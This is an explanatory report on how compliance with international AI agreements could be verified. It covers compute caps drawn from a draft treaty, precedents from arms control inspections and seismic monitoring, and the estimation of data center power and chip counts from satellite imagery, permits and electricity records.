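# Verifying compliance with AI agreements and protecting the means of verification

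## What an AI agreement would limit and what verification must show

Verification of AI agreements means checking whether states that promise to limit advanced artificial intelligence keep that promise. The idea comes from arms control, where governments have counted each other's missiles from space and sent inspectors into each other's plants. As with arms, a government that suspects a rival of cheating has little reason to hold back its own AI developers, so states may never agree to a limit they cannot check. The means of verification also need protection, because a state with something to hide can blind a satellite, spoof a sensor or delay an inspector.

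No AI agreement with verification provisions was in force as of late November 2026. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended then with two more years of discussion planned and no binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September, the Council of Europe's AI convention still needed four more ratifications to enter into force, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced that month provides for an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) report in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

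### Why the limits fall on computing power

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the best of its time. It contains hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called weights, and training sets their values. Chips run a batch of text through the network, measure the error in the output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat with the next batch. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. "Compute" means processing capacity, or the amount of it that a job uses.

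Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the field's yardstick. One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. (The exact figure is 989 trillion in a 16-bit number format. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use it to define the "H100-equivalent", a unit for counting other chips by their performance relative to one H100.) No cluster runs at peak speed, since chips sit idle while data arrive from memory and from other chips, so suppose this one manages 40%. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

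10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A single H100 chip would need almost 2,500 years to do this, so developers connect thousands of chips, and training still takes months. Even 10,000 chips is now a modest number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, puts frontier development near hundreds of thousands of chips as of early 2025.

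The cluster also needs power. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, and the CPUs, network switches, cooling and power conversion losses add to that. A fair assumption is 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, or 10 to 15 megawatts for the site.

The calculation also works in reverse, but less precisely. If an observer knows only that a site full of H100s draws 10 megawatts, the site could hold anywhere from about 6,700 to 10,000 chips. At 30% to 50% utilization, those chips would perform between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Not knowing the type of chip would widen the range further. Wasil and colleagues expect such coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations. Total energy use also doesn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

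Still, compute is the best available basis for verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, argues that frontier developers need it, that the hardware is bulky enough to detect, and that anyone can measure it in standard units. States can also withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues found the alternatives worse, because electricity has too many other uses for a verifier to account for all of it and an algorithm takes up almost no physical space. The UN board also judges today's tools for interpreting a finished model's inner workings too weak to prove much to another party.

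### What states would limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty with specific numbers, which makes it a convenient, though demanding, example. They want to stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they deliberately chose low thresholds. They call the numbers guesses.

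The central rule would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main cap, many with weights that anyone can download. Nobody can recall those, but states could stop developers from substantially rebuilding them.

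For training runs below the cap, a state would report every run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then approve the run in writing or refuse it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a much lighter version, in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies check for that notice before renting out the chips.

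A third limit would apply to hardware regardless of its use. No one could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. States would have 120 days to find such clusters, list them and move them to declared sites. The draft would also ban research that endangers verification.

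The cap on clusters exists to make the cap on training enforceable. The table applies the assumptions of the worked example (16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization) to the draft's thresholds.

| Threshold | What it triggers | 10,000 H100s reach it in | 16 H100s reach it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report and approval before the run | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | 7 hours | 6 months |
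| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 3 days | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips, about a week to reach the lowest threshold and two years to reach the highest. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast, and 50% utilization, which they call optimistic. On either set of assumptions, a prohibited run would be slow on two servers but would take the large cluster only a few days. The gap would narrow over time because, by the estimate they cite, the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year.

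A FLOP cap is easy to state, but it treats a harmless model and a dangerous one alike if they took the same amount of computation to train. The natural alternative is a rule about the model itself. Under one such rule, described by Baker and colleagues, developers must test each frontier model for how much it would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, they must reduce it and show in further tests that they have done so before deploying the model widely. Baker and colleagues' list of possible rules also includes public disclosure of large models, shared access to them, and restrictions on models specialized for military use.

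Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than compute, but they object that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing therefore has to wait until the model exists, and if the result is alarming, states must control the model's use and guard its weights as well as police new training. Baker and colleagues concede that current tests measure risk poorly and that a verifier could confirm compliance with a technical rule that fails to achieve its purpose. The choice between a compute cap and a capability test therefore depends mostly on how dangerous one expects the next untested model to be, and someone who thinks it could be catastrophic will accept a crude cap.

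### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues argue that verifying any rule comes down to checking the same four claims. They adapted their scheme from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. Each party first reports its large clusters and the work they do. Declared compute means the chips and uses in those reports, and undeclared compute means any that are missing from them.

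Suppose a state declares the 10,000-chip site and reports that the chips spent the last 90 days running an existing chatbot. The verifier first has to establish that the chips did the declared work, because the site might have been training a new model the whole time.

An accurate report can describe a violation too. A developer might declare a training run whose data include prohibited biological sequences, or a deployment that lacked a required approval, and hope that nobody looks closely. So the verifier also has to establish that the declared work has the properties the rule requires, which is the purpose of the safety tests.

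An operator could also leave some of a known site's work out of its report. If it accounts for 60 of the 90 days and the chips were busy for all of them, the missing month amounts to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's ban threshold. Even ten percent of the quarter's capacity is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so to rule out a single prohibited run at this one site, the verifier's accounting would have to be accurate to within about 3%. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of chips running for months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from noise with methods that depend on sampling and approximation. A treaty with thresholds as low as those of Scher and colleagues would require more precision than Baker and colleagues promise from these methods.

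Last, the verifier has to establish that no hidden data centers exist. These could be an undeclared cluster inside a declared building, or a large collection of chips that one owner has scattered over many small sites.

If all four claims hold, no large-scale use of compute can have broken the rules. But verification is only as good as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat needs just one route and will take the one where it is least likely to get caught. Suppose a regime catches 95% of false reports, bad properties and unreported use, but only 20% of hidden data centers. A competent cheat would hide a data center and face a 20% chance of being caught, and spending money to raise the 95% to 99% would not change that. A state could also commit several violations at once, each too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold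 for each check at half the level that the overall rule allows.

### Who observes, who judges, who acts

Monitoring and verification are different jobs, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring is collecting observations, such as satellite photographs, power readings and chip logs. Verification is judging compliance from those observations. For example, an analyst might use a meter reading of 12 megawatts, collected through monitoring, to conclude that the 5,000 H100s declared at a site could not draw that much power. Enforcement is what other states do next, whether they impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or go further.

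In the nuclear field, different bodies do these last two jobs. The IAEA verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. AI chips could do both jobs if engineers built them to detect and block prohibited work. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such blocking, because whoever controls the mechanism could abuse it. A state might also turn inspectors away. This wouldn't prove what is inside the site, but a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation.

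A verdict on compliance is useful only if it arrives in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early" as well as "reliable", so that it comes before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. Quarterly inspections would be far too late at the 10,000-chip site, where the cluster passes 10²⁴ FLOP on the third day. This is a good argument for the draft's requirement that inspectors approve a run before it begins.

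Evidence about compliance can come from outside a site, from access to it, or from the hardware itself. States can gather outside evidence without anyone's permission, using their own satellites, remote sensors and other intelligence collection, known in arms control as national technical means (NTM). Wasil and colleagues also count whistleblowers, customs records and financial data as NTM. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers require the consent of the state under suspicion. Hardware checks, such as chips that report their own location or flag unauthorized work, also require the manufacturers' cooperation and years of lead time. Cooperative measures are steps that a monitored state takes to make checking possible, such as making declarations, giving inspectors access and leaving equipment in view of satellites.

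Satellites and customs records help most in checking for hidden data centers. They are of little use for the other three claims, because one state cannot reliably observe another's computations from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes this point. Checking those claims requires cooperation and probably special hardware. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Still, their forecast depends on equipment that mostly hasn't been built, and Baker and colleagues warn that cheaters could probably get around the chip-level methods until much more research is done.

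## What arms control treaties show about monitoring and inspection

### Counting missiles from space

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles only after each could observe the other's from orbit. American photographic satellites began flying in 1960 under the Corona program, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021). By 1968 American analysts trusted the pictures enough to report that the Soviet Union had started no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. They reasoned that if such a missile had been there, Corona would have photographed it, according to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review. A verifier of an AI agreement would have to make the same kind of claim about hidden data centers. The claim was reasonable for missiles because a launch complex is large, slow to build and hard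 to mistake for anything else.

Political acceptance of satellite monitoring took longer. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen still called spying by satellite unlawful, according to a declassified study from the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites. By 1965 some American arms control officials were arguing that their government could adequately verify a limit on missile launchers. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet objections faded once Moscow had its own reconnaissance satellites.

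The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, one on missile defenses (the ABM Treaty) and one on offensive missiles. The phrase "national technical means of verification" first appeared in the ABM Treaty, according to *Verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The vague wording was convenient because, according to National Reconnaissance Office records, the United States had not officially acknowledged its reconnaissance satellites even in June, after the agreements became public.

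The offensive agreement froze the number of launchers, such as silos, which a satellite can count. But satellites can't see how many warheads a missile in a closed silo carries, or what is inside a factory. Later treaties closed some of these gaps by requiring the monitored state to help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, NTM still supply most of the information, but since the 1980s treaties have also required data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. A data exchange gives the other side a list of items and their locations, notifications keep the list current, and inspectors can check its accuracy by visiting sites.

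The United States considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat, even if it could not detect every violation.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and continued to assemble a permitted missile, the SS-25. The two were hard to tell apart from outside. Their first stages looked alike, and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters.

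On July 2, 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived in Votkinsk, then a closed city, to watch the gate of its missile plant. The treaty allowed up to 30 inspectors to monitor the plant around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. They could weigh, measure and image any railcar big and heavy enough to carry an SS-20, and eight times a year they could pick a missile and look inside its opened canister. Soviet negotiators had proposed the imaging themselves but later objected to the American machine, CargoScan. The two sides settled the dispute with technical and procedural changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

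Eight looks a year may sound too few. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented figure) and one of them was an SS-20 that had somehow fooled the imaging. Inspectors choosing canisters at random would find it with a probability of 8/80, or 10%. If eight of the 80 were SS-20s, the chance of missing them all would be:

(72/80) × (71/79) × … × (65/73) ≈ 41%

The inspectors would have a 59% chance of catching the cheating within a year and a 93% chance within three. Random checks are likely to catch a sustained program but likely to miss a single violation. They therefore suit missiles better than AI, because one illegal missile changes little, while a cheater may need only one prohibited training run.

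The Soviet Union got its own monitoring post at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. Its 21 inspectors arrived on the same day that the American inspectors arrived in Votkinsk. The Soviet inspectors, always accompanied by American escorts, could stop, measure and weigh any vehicle above a certain size as it left the plant. The Federation of American Scientists calls this right to monitor a private industrial plant "extraordinary". It is a useful precedent for AI because private companies run many of the largest data centers. INF portal monitoring ended on May 31, 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*.

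The German Federal Foreign Office describes this method as treating a plant as a black box, so the verifier learns only from what goes in and comes out. The IAEA has been reluctant to adopt it, partly because nuclear material often comes in bulk instead of as countable items. The problem is worse at a data center. Inspectors at the gate could count racks of chips going in, but a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only one terabyte and could leave on a pocket-size drive or through a cable.

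### Exposing weapons to satellites instead

A host can withdraw its consent to inspections. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, before the treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would keep New START's central limits but replace the inspectors with "cooperative technical means". Each state would expose its weapons so that the other could count them from space.

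A state would open its silo doors while a satellite passed overhead so the other side could see whether there was a missile inside. It would put unique codes on mobile launchers and bombers to help analysts identify and count them. At agreed times it could uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. A photograph could not show whether a cone held a nuclear warhead or was a decoy, but counting the cones would give an upper limit on the number of warheads, because each cone carries at most one.

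The proposal builds on SALT II, the 1979 agreement that relied largely on national technical means (NTM). The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that satellites alone would leave some uncertainty, but argues that the proposal would be easier to negotiate than inspections and would make cheating more expensive.

The upper-limit reasoning also applies to AI. If a state let others see how many racks it was installing at a site, they could assume every slot held the best available chip and calculate the most compute the site could supply. They could not tell from the rack count how the compute was being used.

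### Three inspections or seven

Underground nuclear tests were harder to verify than missiles, and are a closer parallel to AI, because the forbidden event resembled a common and harmless one. Explosions and earthquakes both send seismic waves through the ground. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces how governments tried to tell the two apart.

When Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from just one underground nuclear test. They accepted only one method for identifying an explosion, which was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes it up at every distant station, while an earthquake pulls it down at some of them. The experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the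 rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

Then the estimates got much worse. After new American tests, the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the real number was about zero. Part of the error came from the formula relating seismic magnitude (m) to explosive yield in kilotons (Y):

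- The relation Romney apparently used: m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y
- The relation later measured at the main Soviet test site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Under one formula for converting magnitude to explosive yield, that limit is 19 kilotons, but under another it is only 2.5. The limit would have restricted Soviet tests far more than American negotiators realized. A compute threshold has the same weakness as a limit on danger, because the same amount of compute can correspond to different levels of danger.

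The United States at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered two or three. At one point Kennedy had to write to Khrushchev to clarify that the American ambassador had mentioned eight to ten inspections and no lower number. By April 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three and the United States wanted seven. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a joint letter in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve" and suggested a quota covering several years. But Khrushchev wanted to fix the number before discussing how inspections would work, and the West wanted to settle how they would work first.

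By then, new research had reduced the estimate of unidentified Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year. Seven inspections would have covered 47% to 70% of those, and three 20% to 30%. Even three would have made a large secret test risky, especially if the inspecting side could choose the most suspicious events.

In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two sides and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

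In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sees both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The later record mostly supports him. By the late 1960s seismology had reached the capability Washington wanted in 1963, yet a comprehensive ban did not come until 1996. Richards and Zavales also doubt that Congress would have supported a comprehensive treaty in 1963 even with an agreed number. Still, they think the perceived weakness of seismology, to which the bad estimates contributed, did a great deal to prevent such a treaty.

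### Two decades of testing before a treaty

After another meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish defense researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts, to specify a worldwide seismic network. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025) lists American and Soviet scientists among its early participants, along with experts from more than 20 other countries.

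The group ran three global trials. In 1984 stations reported basic measurements of each tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly over weather services' communication links. In 1991 they also sent the much larger recordings of the waves, and experimental data centers in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed the results. In the last trial, from 1995 to 2000, the group developed a prototype of a single international data center.

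Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. Its monitoring system grew out of these trials, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The account comes from insiders, since NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, took part in the group throughout. The network has since detected all six North Korean tests. Under the treaty, member states judge whether a suspicious event is a violation, instead of a secretariat like the IAEA's. The treaty still isn't in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so.

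The seismologists' group shows that scientists from rival states can build and test a verification system before their governments agree on a treaty. But Daley calls it an imperfect model for AI, because it took two decades and worked within an existing arms control system. He would prefer short rounds of testing, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Another difficulty is that scientists testing AI verification would need someone to volunteer a cluster and a training run, whereas the seismologists practiced mainly on earthquakes, which happen every day and reveal no secrets.

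### Who inspects under 33 treaties

The test ban and the INF Treaty are only two cases. For *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They did this at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, attended by about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. They distinguished between inspections by states of each other, by a new organization the treaty creates, and by an existing organization.

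Bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors only 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that two states can manage mutual inspections but a hundred would struggle to coordinate them. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

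Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA, for instance, keeps cameras and seals at declared nuclear facilities, and the test-ban treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that an AI treaty should create its own inspectorate, which would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspections as a backstop.

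These numbers support only tentative conclusions. The database has 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of the bilateral ones is four at most, and classifying one or two differently would change the tenfold ratio a lot. Mechanisms from the same treaty also aren't independent of each other. More importantly, the analysis shows only an association. Institutions may use more remote monitoring because of what they monitor, such as stored nuclear material or seismic waves, and giving the same job to another kind of inspector might not change how much is used. The findings also cover which methods treaties provide for, but not how often those methods detect violations.

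### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles in silos by counting them, because the missiles have only one purpose, but a chip cluster can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system, partly because the same equipment has both peaceful and military uses. Daley places AI between silos and biotechnology, because a large cluster is easy to recognize but can do both permitted and forbidden work.

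Compliance can be verified even when a technology is dual-use. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the IAEA can tell which by measuring the enrichment level. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI capability before it does damage. The historical record is therefore more encouraging for verifying a cap on compute than for verifying a rule about what a model can do.

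Even a compute cap would need frequent revision. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI progress at 6 to 24 months. The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and a developer can also make a finished model more capable by running it longer for each answer. Daley accepts monitoring training compute in the near term, but not permanently.

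Staffing is another problem. According to figures from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their tenure to seven years. Not every AI inspector would need the skills to build frontier models, since counting chips is simpler than reading training code. Those who did would be expensive to employ, and AI companies would keep trying to hire them away.

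The historical record also has a selection effect, because the Uppsala database contains only treaties that states concluded, and states tend to conclude treaties about things they can check. In 1963, for example, they banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. No past treaty required a verifier to establish what a general-purpose machine had been computing, so the record can't show whether states could do that well enough to rely on it.

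## What satellites and power data reveal about data centers

Satellite images and public records work well for identifying large data centers. They also support rough estimates of the AI chips inside, but they reveal almost nothing about whether those chips are running a forbidden job. Most of the published evidence comes from companies that weren't hiding their sites and often advertised them, so it shows how well outside observation works under favorable conditions.

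### Photographs of buildings and equipment

An optical satellite records sunlight reflected from the ground. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, enough to see when a builder clears land or puts on a roof. Identifying equipment takes pixels of 50 centimeters or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and counting the small fans on some cooling units takes about 30 centimeters. A recent image of that quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

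The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and in August the metal framework was still nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

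According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI company xAI had legal permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A treaty verifier would similarly compare a count of visible objects with a permitted number.

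It is harder to tell whether a finished site is running, because its exterior changes little, but close-up images sometimes help. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's catalog of large AI data centers, covers a campus in Inner Mongolia. In June 2025 Epoch's analysts noticed colored smears on some of one building's cooling fans. The smears are a sign that the fans were spinning, because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, when the blades have moved. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapor above some of the same building's cooling towers and concluded that it was probably still operating. Their timeline has no entries for the almost nine months in between.

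Clouds can block optical images, and roofs hide the equipment inside. Photographs taken during construction sometimes show where the rows of racks will go, but not which chips they will hold.

### Permits and electricity records

Data centers usually need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to carry the site's peak load, so an analyst can estimate the site's planned power from the permit before any equipment arrives. But plans change, many governments don't publish permits, and some of the largest AI sites have backup for much less than their peak load.

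Company documents can be more informative. The developer Crusoe published both the power capacity and the number of chips for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A country that wanted to hide a data center could stop companies from publishing such details.

Utilities measure how much electricity a customer uses, which photographs cannot show. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the typical data center load as high and nearly flat day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, so a steady 10-megawatt load is not enough to identify an AI cluster.

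The usefulness of these records also depends on how often the utility reads the meter. On a monthly bill, three days at full power look the same as 30 days at a tenth of it. Hourly readings would show the difference, but a foreign verifier would need the utility's cooperation to get them. A site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

### How Epoch gets from fans to chips

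Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts combine these sources. They usually start with a news report, company announcement or existing database rather than searching satellite images blindly. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found big buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

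To confirm that a building is a modern AI data center, Epoch looks for a combination of features:

- cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls
- rows of backup generators, which are boxes without fans
- a substation, where high-voltage power lines connect to the site

A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Identifying features vary between countries. Chinese substations, for instance, are often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

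The next step is to estimate power. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. Epoch collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates the power available to the computers, called IT power:

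IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans that are 5.5 meters wide. Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts using standard conversion factors. Some of the heat comes from sources other than IT equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. To correct for this, Epoch assumes that a company like Google needs at most 1.2 watts in total for every watt of IT power, which would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.

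The last step is to convert power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same machine, and IT overhead covers the other computing equipment in the building. For some servers Epoch uses 1.74 for the two combined, a figure it derived from a recent Nvidia system. Suppose an analyst finds 12 megawatts of IT power and somehow knows that the chips are 700-watt H100s:

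12,000,000 watts ÷ (700 watts × 1.74) ≈ 9,900 chips

Usually nobody outside the company knows the type of chip. Epoch then infers it from the chips that the owner had bought by about three months before the building opened. The choice matters a lot, as some of Epoch's estimates show. (The last column divides its compute figure by its power figure. Epoch counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic.)

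| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Omaha | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| QTS Atlanta | SpaceXAI | 17 MW | 11,000 | 650 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

The figures for Abilene come from the main page of Epoch AI's catalog, and those for the other sites from their own entries, including Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *xAI QTS Atlanta*. These ratios aren't independent measurements, because Epoch often calculates compute from power and an assumed chip. Still, they show how much compute can vary between sites with the same power. A 12-megawatt site would have about 5,700 H100-equivalents at Horinger's ratio and 14,800 at Abilene's.

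### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch found the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had only another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. However, its analysts adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference data, which partly explains the good fit.

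If the power estimate for the 12-megawatt site were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and the chip type were unknown, the site could hold between about 4,100 and 20,800 H100-equivalents. Even the low figure is more than 250 times the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so an analyst could easily tell that the site must be declared. But the method is far from the 3% accuracy needed to rule out a prohibited training run at a declared site.

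Misidentifying equipment leads to worse errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic number for a building of that size. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

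Several independent sources can narrow the range of power estimates for a data center. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some of these came from direct reports of the site's power, which a verifier might not have for a secret site.

### How much of the world's compute Epoch has found

By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its catalog covered 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total precisely. In September, the estimate was 44%, across 86 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 figure, that Epoch had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, is out of date.

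The older figure of "20.2 million chips" also probably counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. When Epoch AI introduced its data on chip ownership, it estimated that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch's 46% coverage isn't the chance that a given data center would be found, because Epoch looks mainly for the largest sites, started with the United States, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Many of the missing data centers are probably ordinary sites that it hasn't studied yet. An intelligence agency with more analysts and better satellites would find more of them. But Epoch relies heavily on announcements and permits, which a cheating state wouldn't publish.

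Researchers can trace chips to owners more easily than to buildings. Of the 20.2 million, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to a particular company. Epoch assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

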